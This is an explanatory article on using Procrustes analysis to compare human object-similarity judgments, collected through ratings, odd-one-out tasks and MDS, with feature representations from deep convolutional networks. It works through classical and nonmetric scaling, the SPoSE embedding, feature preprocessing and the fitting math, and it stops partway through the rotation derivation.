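# Using Procrustes analysis to compare human object similarity with deep-network features

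## Similarity as geometry in people and networks

Procrustes analysis is a statistical method for comparing the shapes of two sets of points. It shifts, rotates, and uniformly scales one set to bring its points as close as possible to their counterparts in the other. The remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes distance, measures how much the shapes differ. To compare people with an artificial neural network, researchers derive one set of points from people's judgments of how similar objects are and the other from the network's responses to pictures of the same objects.

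### Objects as points

A single human rating or network response carries little information. A person might rate a cup and a mug 2 on a nine-point scale, where 1 means very similar, while a unit in a network outputs 0.7 for the picture of the cup. These numbers have no common unit, so they can't be compared directly. But if the person rates a hammer as very different from both the cup and the mug, and the network's responses to the hammer are also far from its responses to the other two, then the two patterns of similarity match despite their different units. Eight objects make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so as objects are added, the full pattern soon becomes hard to match by chance.

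The psychologist Roger Shepard gave this idea its usual form in 1968. As *Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* (Edelman, Cutzu and Duvdevani-Bar, 1996) explains, he proposed that similarities among internal representations should correspond to similarities among the objects, though the brain's representation of a tomato need not itself be red or round. Shepard called this a second-order isomorphism because the correspondence holds between relations. In 1970, he and Susan Chipman asked people to judge from memory how alike the shapes of 15 US states were. They then used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places objects in a few dimensions so that distances between points reproduce judged dissimilarities. States of similar elongation were near one another, and the layout was much the same whether people saw the outlines or only imagined them.

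Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brains and computer models in the same way, treating each neuron or model unit as one dimension of a space and each object as a point whose coordinates are the activities of those neurons or units. They argue that the arrangement of the points matters for what a system can do next, since objects that lie close together are easy to group and to generalize across. Two systems might both keep cats separable from chairs and still arrange the individual cats differently. Comparing the distances between points also lets researchers avoid the difficult task of matching neurons in one system to units in another.

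Distance is an imperfect model of similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes Amos Tversky's 1977 objection that people's similarity judgments are asymmetric and shift with context, while distances between fixed points are symmetric and constant. It also describes Robert Nosofsky's 1986 reply that geometry fits human judgment very well when the dimensions have context-specific weights.

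### What a convolutional network supplies

A deep convolutional network is an image-processing neural network whose early layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Each filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. The result is called an activation, and all the activations from one filter form a feature map. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the design to cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to bars of a particular orientation at a particular place. Between rounds of filtering, the network usually keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of a map (max-pooling), which shrinks the map and makes the response less dependent on exact position. The last few layers drop the spatial layout,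 and the final layer has one unit for each category the network can assign.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes networks that are old now, but their simple layout makes it easy to count the activations in each layer. The input is a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and nearly all the filters cover 3 by 3 positions. The first layer has 64 feature maps, and the number doubles after successive poolings until it reaches 512. Two layers of 4,096 units follow, then an output layer with one unit for each of 1,000 categories. One picture of a cup thus produces about 3.2 million activations in the first layer and 4,096 in each of the two layers before the output.

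A feature is one unit, or one feature map reduced to a number, treated as one coordinate of the network's representation. Recording p features for n pictures gives a table Y with n rows and p columns, where each row is a point representing one picture. The human counterpart, X, has n rows and k columns, with k usually small. Each layer of the network has its own Y, so a comparison with the network is always a comparison with some layer of it. Early filters respond to things like oriented edges, and later ones respond to parts of objects.

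Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks to classify pictures, not to judge which objects look alike. Any similarities in the activations are a by-product of that training, which makes agreement with people informative where it occurs. Lindsay notes that many studies of rated similarity find good matches between networks and people, but that one study, using pictures from the website "Totally Looks Like", found resemblances that the networks reproduced poorly.

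### Why the coordinates themselves cannot be compared

Subtracting one table from the other entry by entry fails even when k equals p. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) show why in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* by reordering the units in a network's table of responses. The representation stays the same, but the difference between the original and reordered tables is almost never zero. The human table has a similar problem because MDS uses only distances, which don't determine the position of the origin or the direction of the axes.

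The position, orientation and scale of a set of points are arbitrary. Shifting every point by the same amount leaves all distances unchanged, as does rotating or reflecting the whole set. Reordering the units is a special case of rotation and reflection. Scale is arbitrary because ratings run from 1 to 9, while the range of activations depends on training. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a primer on brain-imaging methods, likens the problem of scale to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. São Paulo is far larger, but that alone does not make their layouts different.

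Procrustes analysis removes only differences that can be undone by a shift, a rotation or reflection, and one uniform change of scale. A combination of these is called a similarity transformation, and no other transformation preserves the ratios between all distances. Any mismatch left after the best fit is therefore a disagreement about which objects are alike, and by how much. A more permissive method that could stretch a single axis would erase some of that disagreement, while a stricter one would count the arbitrary order of the network's units as a difference.

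*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lists rotations among the "nuisance transformations" that the Procrustes distance ignores. But a rotation mixes coordinates, so a network can match the human data perfectly even if no single unit behaves like any single human dimension.

### Recovering a known pattern from people's responses

Early work on human object vision applied Procrustes analysis to shapes whose arrangement the researchers already knew. In *Representation of Similarity in Three-Dimensional Object Discrimination*, Edelman (1995) argued that if people represent shapes as points in a space, their responses to shapes with a known arrangement should reproduce that arrangement. Cutzu and Edelman (1997), in *Representation of Object Similarity in Human Vision*, the longer account of experiments they first published in 1996, used animal-like shapes drawn by computer. Seventy numbers defined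 each shape, so each was a point in a 70-dimensional space. The experimenters chose points that formed a regular pattern, such as a cross, in a single plane.

In three kinds of task, people then compared pairs of shapes for similarity, matched a shape to one they had just seen, or answered from long-term memory. Cutzu and Edelman combined response times and error rates into a measure of how alike two shapes seemed, reasoning that similar shapes are slower to tell apart and easier to confuse. They used MDS to turn these similarities into a two-dimensional configuration, then fitted it to the original plan by Procrustes analysis.

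For the cross, Edelman and colleagues report a Procrustes distance of 0.66 between the plan and the configuration from all subjects together. Shuffling the order of the points 100 times gave an expected chance value of 3.14, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These distances are not shares of the target's spread, which would run from 0 to 1, so 0.66 does not mean that two thirds of the pattern was lost. Simulations could not recover the pattern from distances between the raw images, so the people were not simply comparing pixels. Recovery got consistently worse when the experimenters moved each animal's parts to a common center, producing starlike nonsense objects.

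The same paper contains an early comparison with an artificial network, though not a deep convolutional one. Edelman and colleagues trained one small network for each of several reference shapes to give a constant output for any view of that shape. They then described every other shape by the outputs of all these networks. The resulting configuration lay at a distance of 1.11 from the cross, again compared with about 3.14 by chance. The reference shapes were the corners of the cross, which made a close fit easier. The human and model configurations were each compared with the planned cross, so these distances don't measure how close the two are to each other.

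### Right order, wrong distances

Cutzu and Edelman concluded that human vision can support "metrically veridical" representations of similarity. Two configurations agree metrically if their distances are proportional. This is a stronger condition than ordinal agreement, which requires only that they rank the pairs of objects in the same order of dissimilarity.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities, often using only the ranks. Suppose that for people the cup, mug and hammer form a triangle, with the cup and mug 3 apart, the mug and hammer 4, and the cup and hammer 5. A network with distances of 30, 40 and 50 has a triangle of the same shape, ten times larger. A network with distances of 30, 49 and 50 ranks the pairs identically, but its triangle has a different shape, with the hammer almost as far from the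 mug as from the cup. Rank-based RSA would score both networks as perfect, while the Procrustes distance is zero only for the first. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing rank-based RSA as a comparison of orderings and Procrustes distance as sensitive to the actual distances.

*Representation of objective similarity among three-dimensional shapes in the monkey* (Sugihara, Edelman and Tanaka, 1998) describes one monkey that matched seven shapes forming a triangular pattern in parameter space. In the configuration derived from its errors, the central shape stayed inside the other six, and those six kept their order around it. Simulations ruled out chance, but the result supports only a weak claim of resemblance, because many figures with different proportions would pass the same test.

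Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2001), in *Inferotemporal neurons represent low-dimensional configurations of parameterized shapes*, looked directly for metric structure in perceived similarity. They made 24 closed outlines in three groups of eight, each group forming a square in a two-dimensional parameter space, and had two people rate the similarity of every pair from 1 to 9. The ratings perfectly recovered the order of the shapes around the square in all three groups. They also partly preserved the square form, since the angles at the corners were smaller than those along the sides, which would not happen if the ratings had arranged the shapes in a circle.

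The researchers compared the finer distances with a physical measure, the distance between the shapes' pixels. They measured agreement with a congruence coefficient, which reaches 1 when two sets of distances are proportional and averages about 0.865 for a square against random points. If people's departures from the pixel distances were just noise, the two people in each group should agree with each other less well than each agrees with the pixels. This was true in the first group, where the two people agreed at 0.967 with each other and at 0.973 and 0.989 with the pixels, and the second group looked similar. In the third group, the two people agreed better with each other (0.981) than with the pixels (0.960 and 0.976), because both were more sensitive to one of the two parameters than the pixel distances implied.

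The monkeys in the study showed the same bias for the same group of eight shapes, and so did the responses of 124 neurons in their inferotemporal cortex, a region important for object recognition. This strengthens the human evidence, which comes from only two observers and one group of shapes and would be thin support for a general claim about human vision by itself. Across all three groups of shapes, the neural responses predicted the monkeys' judgments better than pixel distances did. Op de Beeck and colleagues allow that some other physical measure might have fitted better than pixel distance, so the size of the bias depends partly on the measure used.

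The two sets of experiments used different shapes and different measures, and they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A Procrustes distance far below its chance value rules out an accidental resemblance, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 0.66 is noise or a distortion that everyone shares. Shuffled points are also a weak baseline, so "metrically veridical" is a stronger description than the comparison supports. The target for networks has to come from human judgments, because if people distort the distances in a consistent way, a network that reproduced the physical layout exactly would be a slightly wrong model of people.

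### The steps of a comparison

Later studies keep much of this procedure but replace the designed pattern with a human configuration. For instance, *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) rotates MDS configurations from GPT-4o onto an eight-dimensional human space for 360 pictures of rocks.

1. Choose n objects and one set of pictures, and use the same pictures for people and network.
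2. Collect judgments of similarity, and turn them by MDS into the human points X.
3. Run the pictures through the network, pick a layer, and record p features per picture as the network points Y.
4. Bring X and Y to the same number of columns, then find the shift, rotation or reflection, and scale that fit Y to X best, and compute the Procrustes distance.
5. Compare that distance with what shuffled objects give, and with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how far people agree among themselves.
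6. If the fit is poor, look for a subset of features that fits better, or reweight them all, and test the result on held-out objects that played no part in the search.
7. Repeat the comparison with a measure that ignores other things, such as rank-based RSA, before drawing conclusions about how the network represents objects.

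## Turning judgments and activations into two sets of points

People don't report coordinates, so researchers estimate the human points from many small judgments. A network produces thousands of activations for every picture, which researchers reduce to a smaller set of coordinates. Either step can change the shape the points form, and any such change counts as disagreement between people and the network in Procrustes analysis.

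### Collecting the judgments

The most direct method is to ask people to rate the similarity of two pictures, for instance from 1 to 9. A set of n images has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 360 images make 64,620. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, note that separate ratings don't constrain one another, so they can record a pattern of any number of dimensions, or even one that no set of points could reproduce. However, people can't see their earlier ratings, and what they mean by a 4 may drift over a long session.

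People may also stretch the rating scale to suit the objects in front of them. Nosofsky and Osth (2026), in *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, wanted ratings to show whether two apples look more alike than two lamps. They suspected that people who rate one category at a time use the whole scale for each, so they chose among 36 categories at random on each trial and always paired two pictures from the same category. Average similarity ran from 3.6 for lamps to 5.9 for backpacks. They avoided mixed pairs because two loaves of bread look almost identical compared with a loaf and a lamp, which would squeeze all the bread ratings into the top of the scale. Using the whole scale for each category would make every category spread equally wide in the human points, while squeezing the ratings would turn each category into a tight clump. Either way,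 a network with more realistic spreads would fit the human points badly.

Asking people to choose between pictures avoids the need for a rating scale. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. In the better-match task, they decide which of two pictures is more like a third. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with people's judgments of words, uses the better-match task because raters differ in how they use numerical scales. The drawback is that there are many possible questions. Any of three pictures can serve as the reference, so there are three better-match questions for every odd-one-out question. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) counts 360 better-match questions for ten images.

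A single choice shows which pair is closer, but not by how much. That information comes from how often people agree, so it matters how researchers treat split votes. *AlignFace* (2026), which collected better-match judgments of faces, drops triplets where between 30% and 70% of people chose the same face. Dropping them gives clean labels but would be a poor way to build a configuration, because an even split is good evidence that two distances are nearly equal.

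Researchers can also get more from each trial. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) showed people one picture surrounded by eight others and asked for the best and second-best matches. Each answer gives 13 comparisons, because the first choice is a better match than seven pictures and the second is a better match than six. They covered 50,000 images in 384,277 trials, out of more than 10³⁶ possible ones. To choose the trials, they repeatedly fitted a configuration of points to the answers so far and picked those likely to be most informative. Random trials would mostly have shown unrelated things, such as a fire truck, a banana and a squid, and people choose among those almost arbitrarily.

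Arranging pictures on a screen is faster still. People drag similar pictures together and dissimilar ones apart, and the distances between the pictures become the data. One arrangement of 36 pictures covers 630 pairs. *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database* (Robbins, Hout and colleagues, 2025) used 4,563 arrangements to cover all 719,400 pairs among 1,200 images at least three times each.

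The drawback is that a screen is flat. Four objects that are all equally unlike one another form a tetrahedron, which can't be flattened without stretching some distances and squeezing others. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore have each person arrange the whole set first and then a series of subsets. A program picks the subsets to cover the pairs with the weakest evidence, which are often objects that the person had crowded into a corner. It then rescales the arrangements to match and averages them. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, used this method with 16 people and 96 photographs. With only one arrangement per person, the human points may come out too flat, and a network would then fit worse because it correctly separates objects along a third dimension.

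| Method | One trial | Trials for 360 images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | Rate two pictures on a scale | 64,620 to rate each pair once | The meaning of the scale drifts |
| Odd one out | Pick one picture of three | 7.7 million possible, so researchers sample | Each answer carries little information |
| Better match | Pick which of two pictures is more like a third | 23.1 million possible, so researchers sample | No comparison between the two options |
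| Arrangement | Place 36 pictures on a screen | At least 103 for every pair to appear once | Only two dimensions per trial |

Kriegeskorte and Mur tested whether the judgment format changes the measured dissimilarities. Four people judged 12 shapes by repeated arrangement, by pairwise judgment, and by sorting all the pairs along a line. Dissimilarities from repeated arrangement correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those from the other two methods, and at 0.93 with those from a second session on another day. The format therefore made a small difference, at least for four people judging simple shapes.

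The wording of the question may matter more. Robbins and colleagues told people to judge only appearance and ignore what the objects were for. Without that instruction, people may put a hammer with a saw because both are tools. If the network's features capture only appearance, the fit will be poor for such pairs because of how the question was worded, not necessarily because of a flaw in the network's vision.

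### Classical scaling

MDS turns the table of dissimilarities into points. Classical scaling, its oldest form, treats the dissimilarities as true distances and recovers the points by algebra:

1. Square every entry of the n by n table of dissimilarities.
2. Subtract from each squared entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −1/2. This is double centring, and the result is a table B.
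3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of B. The eigenvectors are the directions in which the points spread, and each eigenvalue is the amount of squared spread in its direction.
4. Keep the k largest eigenvalues, and multiply each of their eigenvectors by the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the k columns of X.

The second step works because the squared distance between points i and j equals |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. When the origin is at the center of the points, subtracting the means cancels the first two terms. This leaves only the term containing the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ, which is the sum of the products of the two points' coordinates, so B = XXᵀ.

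Take the earlier triangle, with the cup and mug 3 apart, the mug and hammer 4, and the cup and hammer 5. The squared distances are 9, 16 and 25, and double centring gives

| B | Cup | Mug | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5.78 | −0.22 | −5.56 |
| Mug | −0.22 | 2.78 | −2.56 |
| Hammer | −5.56 | −2.56 | 8.11 |

The eigenvalues are 12.96, 3.70 and 0. The points are therefore (2.15, 1.07) for the cup, (0.66, −1.53) for the mug and (−2.81, 0.46) for the hammer, and the distances between them are exactly 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the first column would preserve 78% of the squared spread, but the cup and mug would be only 1.5 apart.

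Real judgments may not be consistent with any set of points. If someone rates the dissimilarity between cup and mug as 1, mug and hammer as 1, and cup and hammer as 3, no triangle has those sides, and one eigenvalue is negative. Large negative eigenvalues are a sign that the ratings don't behave like distances.

A subtler problem is that ratings have no true zero. Adding 10 to every dissimilarity keeps the differences between them, but turns the 3-4-5 triangle into a 13-14-15 triangle, which is nearly equilateral. Procrustes analysis can't undo this, because adding a constant is not a change of scale. If every dissimilarity includes a large added constant, classical scaling places all the objects almost equally far apart, and the eigenvalues fall off slowly.

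### Nonmetric scaling and stress

Nonmetric MDS avoids the problem by using only the order of the dissimilarities. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, traces the idea to two papers by Shepard in 1962. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, gave it a precise measure of error, which he called stress:

stress = √( Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² )

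Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the current configuration. The d̂ᵢⱼ values are as close to these distances as possible while keeping the judged order, so a pair judged more dissimilar never gets a smaller d̂. The program starts from some configuration, computes the d̂ values, moves the points to reduce stress, and repeats until stress stops falling. Dividing by Σdᵢⱼ² prevents the program from reducing stress just by shrinking the whole configuration.

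Suppose people judge the cup and mug most alike, then the mug and hammer, then the cup and hammer, but the current distances are 3, 5 and 4. The last two are in the wrong order, and the closest correction sets both to 4.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances to 50, so the stress is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. NCSS's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a software manual, quotes Kruskal's rule of thumb that 0.2 is poor, 0.1 fair, 0.05 good and 0.025 excellent, but warns against relying on these labels. Stress tends to rise with the number of objects and fall with the number of dimensions, so 0.1 can be impressive for a hundred objects in two dimensions and meaningless for five.

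When there are few objects, the order of their dissimilarities only loosely constrains the distances between them. Any triangle with its sides in the right order has zero stress, so nonmetric MDS, like rank-based RSA, can't tell the earlier 30-40-50 triangle from the 30-49-50 one. With 360 images in eight dimensions, 64,620 ordered dissimilarities constrain 2,880 coordinates, so the distances can vary much less. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013), in *Examining Similarity Structure*, therefore advise using a relatively large number of objects. Running the program from several random starts is a useful check. If the Procrustes distance to the network changes from run to run but stress does not, the judgments haven't determined the shape.

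Some metric models lie between these two forms and fit a curve linking ratings to distances. Nosofsky and Osth compared a straight line with an exponential curve, along which similarity falls steeply at first and then levels off as distance grows. In three dimensions, the exponential model explained an average of 88% of the variance within a category, and the linear model explained 80%. They then used the points to predict how often people would mistake a new picture from each category for one they had already seen. The predictions correlated with the actual error rates at 0.70 for the exponential model, 0.68 for the linear model and 0.57 for nonmetric MDS. Since the two metric models performed almost equally well, their advantage came mostly from keeping one scale for all the categories, which nonmetric MDS had discarded by fitting each category separately.

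### How many dimensions

More dimensions always allow a closer fit, and with n − 1 of them nonmetric MDS can bring stress to zero for any set of judgments. Researchers usually plot the stress or the eigenvalues against the number of dimensions and look for an elbow, where further dimensions stop improving the fit much. They may also use statistics that penalize each extra coordinate, or fit the points to judgments from half the participants and test them on judgments from the other half.

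These methods often disagree. For Nosofsky and Osth's exponential model, one common penalty (AIC) favored four dimensions and another (BIC) favored two. Four dimensions also did best on the held-out participants, but only slightly better than three or five. Robbins and colleagues saw an elbow at four but kept ten, arguing that too many dimensions do less harm than too few.

That is reasonable for a database of pictures, but extra dimensions can worsen the fit in a Procrustes comparison. If k is too small, the points for objects that people distinguish overlap, and a network that separates those objects fits worse. If k is too large, the last columns of X contain mostly noise, which no network should be able to match, so the Procrustes distance tends to rise with k even as stress falls. This effect is smaller with classical scaling, where later columns have less and less spread. Reporting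 the comparison for several values of k shows whether the conclusion depends on k.

### Asymmetry and context

MDS discards features of similarity judgments that led Tversky to object to modeling similarity as distance. Kriegeskorte and Mur give two examples: people may judge Korea more similar to China than China to Korea, and a cat and a dog may seem more alike when a bird is added to the set. MDS needs one number per pair, so researchers average the two directions or don't ask for both. Distances between activations are also symmetric, so researchers can't detect this loss from the Procrustes distance.

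In the odd-one-out task, the third picture is the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. Averaging over many third objects may therefore not describe any single context well. A network can then match the average configuration while missing how people compare one animal with another. Repeating the Procrustes analysis within a category, using only triplets from that category, would reveal this.

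Averaging over people creates a similar compromise. If half of them care mainly about color and half about shape, the average configuration weights both equally and matches neither group. Shinkareva and colleagues discuss INDSCAL, a form of MDS in which everyone shares the same dimensions but each person can weight them differently.

### SPoSE and the THINGS judgments

The largest set of human judgments for this purpose covers 1,854 everyday objects, each shown in a photograph without a label. Asking people to pick the odd one out from every possible set of three objects would take 1.06 billion trials. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.7 million trials, about 0.4% of the total, from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*.

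With so few of the possible triplets, researchers don't first fill in a table of dissimilarities and then scale it. They fit coordinates directly to the choices. Zheng and colleagues introduced the method, called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and defines the similarity sᵢⱼ of two objects as the dot product of their lists. The probability that people pair i with j and reject k is

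P = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

If the cup and mug have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 with the hammer, the model predicts that 79% of people will reject the hammer. Fitting finds coordinates that make the observed choices probable while keeping down a penalty proportional to the sum of all the coordinates. The penalty pushes most coordinates to zero. Zheng and colleagues began with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained after the penalty shrank the others almost to zero. Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions with the larger set of judgments.

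The axes of an MDS configuration can be rotated freely, but SPoSE's axes are fixed by its two extra conditions, the ban on negative numbers and the penalty on the sum of absolute values. The choices alone wouldn't fix them, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged, just as it does distances. For example, rotating objects at (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). This introduces a negative number and increases the penalty by raising the sum of absolute values from 2 to 2.83. The fitted axes therefore tend to line up with properties that some objects have and most lack, such as being an animal, made of metal, or red.

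The dimensions are not perfectly fixed, however. Across Zheng and colleagues' runs from different random starts, an average of about 39 dimensions in one run could be matched to dimensions in another with a correlation of at least 0.8. The number of dimensions also depends on the method. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses only 35 for the same THINGS judgments and predicts held-out choices almost as well (63.97% correct, against 64.12% for SPoSE and 33% for guessing). Disagreement among people limits the accuracy of both methods to about 68%.

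There is good evidence that such a small sample is enough for broad comparisons. Zheng and colleagues collected judgments on every possible triplet of 48 objects, each from a different category, and refitted SPoSE without any triplet containing two of those objects. The predicted similarities still correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. Finer distinctions need more data. When Hebart and colleagues went from 1.46 million to 4.7 million judgments, predictions of similarity within single categories improved in seven of eight datasets.

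SPoSE's readable axes give no advantage in Procrustes analysis, because the analysis can rotate the points onto other axes. Its coordinates can also mislead, because SPoSE models similarity as a dot product while Procrustes analysis works with distances. Objects at (3, 0) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 3 but are 2 apart, whereas two objects both at (1, 0) have a dot product of 1 and no distance between them. If researchers use the SPoSE table directly as X, objects with large coordinates end up far from everything else, including the objects people group them with.

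One remedy is to use the model to compute how often people would pair any two objects, across all possible third objects, and apply MDS to the result. Another is to give all the lists about the same vector length, since dot products and distances then rank the pairs almost identically. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, added a penalty that pushes the lists toward a length of 1, though they did so to make the fitting more stable.

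### Choosing the layer and the pictures

The network must receive the same pictures that people judged. If people saw a white mug and the network receives a red one, the difference in color becomes part of the mismatch. Cropping can cause the same problem, because many networks take a square picture and the crop may cut off the end of a hammer. Such errors are easy to spot when a few objects account for much of the mismatch.

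Researchers often use a late layer, just before the one that assigns categories. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* takes features from that point in its image classifiers, and Takahashi and colleagues use the final layer before the output. Early layers are less suitable because they respond to edges at particular places, so pictures with similar outlines or backgrounds land close together even when they show different objects. The output layer's units stand for the trained categories, so it can only represent an object outside those categories as some mixture of them. If researchers try every layer and report the best, they need to test that layer on held-out objects, because choosing the highest score can inflate the result.

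The network's training also matters. Takahashi and colleagues tried to match each of the 1,854 THINGS objects in a model to the same object in the human data, using only the distances between objects within each set. The best models, which had been trained to match pictures with captions, got about 20% right. Models trained on pictures alone, without labels, did no better than chance on individual objects, though they recovered some of the broad categories. A poor fit from one network is therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

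### Pooling, standardizing and measuring distance

A late convolutional layer records where in the picture each filter responded. In Simonyan and Zisserman's networks, the last round of pooling leaves 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 25,088 activations. Averaging each map over its positions reduces these to 512 features. Without averaging, two pictures of the same mug can lie far apart because the mug is on the left in one and on the right in the other, but averaging discards information about how the parts are arranged. A small object on a plain background also gets weaker averages than a large one, so the distances may partly reflect how much of the frame each object fills. Sorting the network points by the object's position or size shows whether either affects the distances.

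Centring subtracts each feature's mean over the n pictures. Procrustes analysis does this anyway, but centring also affects principal components and angles, so it should come before both.

Standardizing centres each feature and then divides it by its standard deviation, so that all features have the same spread. Unlike centring alone, this changes the shape of the configuration. It prevents a few features with large activations from dominating the distances, but it also makes features that hardly ever respond count as much as the rest. If a unit is active for just one of 360 pictures, that picture's standardized value is √359, or about 19 standard deviations above the mean, however weak the activation was. A few such units can push a picture far away from all the others. A unit that never responds has a standard deviation of zero and has to be removed before the division.

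Neither standardizing the features nor leaving them unchanged is neutral, because standardizing reweights them without using the human data. The sensible default is to leave the features as the network produces them and report the standardized result as a check. If the two results differ greatly, the fit depends on a small number of very strong or very weak features.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two pictures' rows of activations. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the rows, so it ignores how strong the activations are overall. If one picture gives activations of (1, 2) and another gives (2, 4), their Euclidean distance is 2.24 and their cosine distance is 0. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* uses Euclidean distance in its rock study, and Takahashi and colleagues use cosine distance. Cosine distance makes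 sense when overall strength reflects contrast or object size, which people may disregard, but it also discards any information in overall strength that people do use.

Procrustes analysis needs coordinates rather than a table of distances, so researchers who want to use cosine distance can divide each row of Y by its length. The squared Euclidean distance between two rows of length 1 is twice their cosine distance, so ranking pairs by either distance gives the same order. Activations from most layers are never negative, which makes all the rows point in roughly the same direction and all the cosine distances small. Centring the features before dividing by length spreads out the directions of the rows.

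### Bringing X and Y to the same width

X may now have 8 columns and Y 4,096, but most of Y's columns are redundant. After centring, the n rows of Y add up to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others. At most n − 1 rows are independent, so n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. Two points lie on a line and three in a plane, which is why the triangle of cup, mug and hammer had a third eigenvalue of 0. For 360 pictures, the 4,096 features span at most 359 dimensions. Principal component analysis rotates the points so that the first column has as much spread as possible, the second has as much as possible of what remains, and so on. It can therefore cut Y to 359 columns without changing any distance between the points.

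Y still has 359 columns and X has 8. One solution is to pad X with columns of zeros, which doesn't change the distance between any two objects. The other is to reduce Y to k columns using principal components or MDS. With Euclidean distances, classical MDS and principal components give the same points, apart from reflections.

Whether researchers pad X or cut Y can decide the result. For example, a network's features might contain the human configuration exactly, plus an equally large, unrelated pattern for the backgrounds of the pictures. If researchers pad X, the best fit shrinks the network's points by half. The shrinking leaves an error equal to a quarter of the human points' squared spread, and the background pattern adds another quarter, so the Procrustes distance is 0.5. If they instead cut Y to k columns, the distance is 0 when the background pattern is slightly weaker than the human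 one, because the cut removes it, and 1 when it is slightly stronger, because it replaces the human pattern.

Padding therefore compares the network's whole geometry with the human one, so everything else the network represents counts as error. Cutting keeps only the network's strongest dimensions and can miss a weaker one that people care about. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* gives an example, although its similarities came from GPT-4o's ratings rather than activations. When the researchers cut GPT-4o's configuration to eight dimensions, its best match to the human red-green hue dimension correlated at only 0.32. With ten dimensions, the correlation rose to 0.80.

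Human points can go through the same reduction. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduces the SPoSE coordinates to the principal components that explain 95% of their variance, which loses the interpretable axes but changes the distances between objects little. For the network, the safest approach is to start with padding, then repeat the comparison with Y cut to k, 2k and 4k columns, padding X where necessary. If the Procrustes distance falls sharply at one of these widths, the columns just added contain information that people use and that the narrower version lacked. If it rises steadily, the added columns mostly contain variation that has no counterpart in the human judgments.

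## Computing the Procrustes distance

Once X and Y have the same number of columns, researchers can fit the network points to the human ones. Gower (1975) explains in *Generalized Procrustes Analysis* that the method is named after Procrustes, an innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed.

The problem has an exact solution. Peter Schönemann published the general solution for rotation in 1966. Unlike a 1952 version, it works even when some columns are redundant or contain only zeros, as padded columns do. Schönemann and Carroll (1970) added the shift and uniform scale in *Fitting One Matrix to Another Under Choice of a Central Dilation*, partly so that researchers could compare nonmetric MDS results from different samples.

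### Centring

The quantity to minimize is the sum, over all n objects, of the squared distance between the human point xᵢ and the fitted network point:

squared mismatch = Σ |xᵢ − (s·yᵢQ + t)|²

Here t is the shift, s is the scale, and Q is an orthogonal matrix, a square table of numbers whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying the points by Q rotates or reflects them without changing the distances between them.

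The first step is to centre both tables, which puts the middle of each configuration at the origin. The best shift is then zero, whatever the rotation and scale. To see why, let eᵢ be the gap xᵢ − s·yᵢQ for object i. Both sets of points now average to zero, so the gaps do too, and a further shift t gives

Σ|eᵢ − t|² = Σ|eᵢ|² + n|t|²

The cross term −2t·Σeᵢ is zero because the gaps eᵢ sum to zero, so any shift t away from the common center adds n|t|² to the mismatch. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) proves the same result for fits without scaling.

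### Why one rotation is best

Let ‖X‖² be the sum of the squares of all the entries in the centred table X, which is the squared spread of the human points. Multiplying out the mismatch gives

‖X − sYQ‖² = ‖X‖² + s²‖Y‖² − 2s·tr(XᵀYQ)

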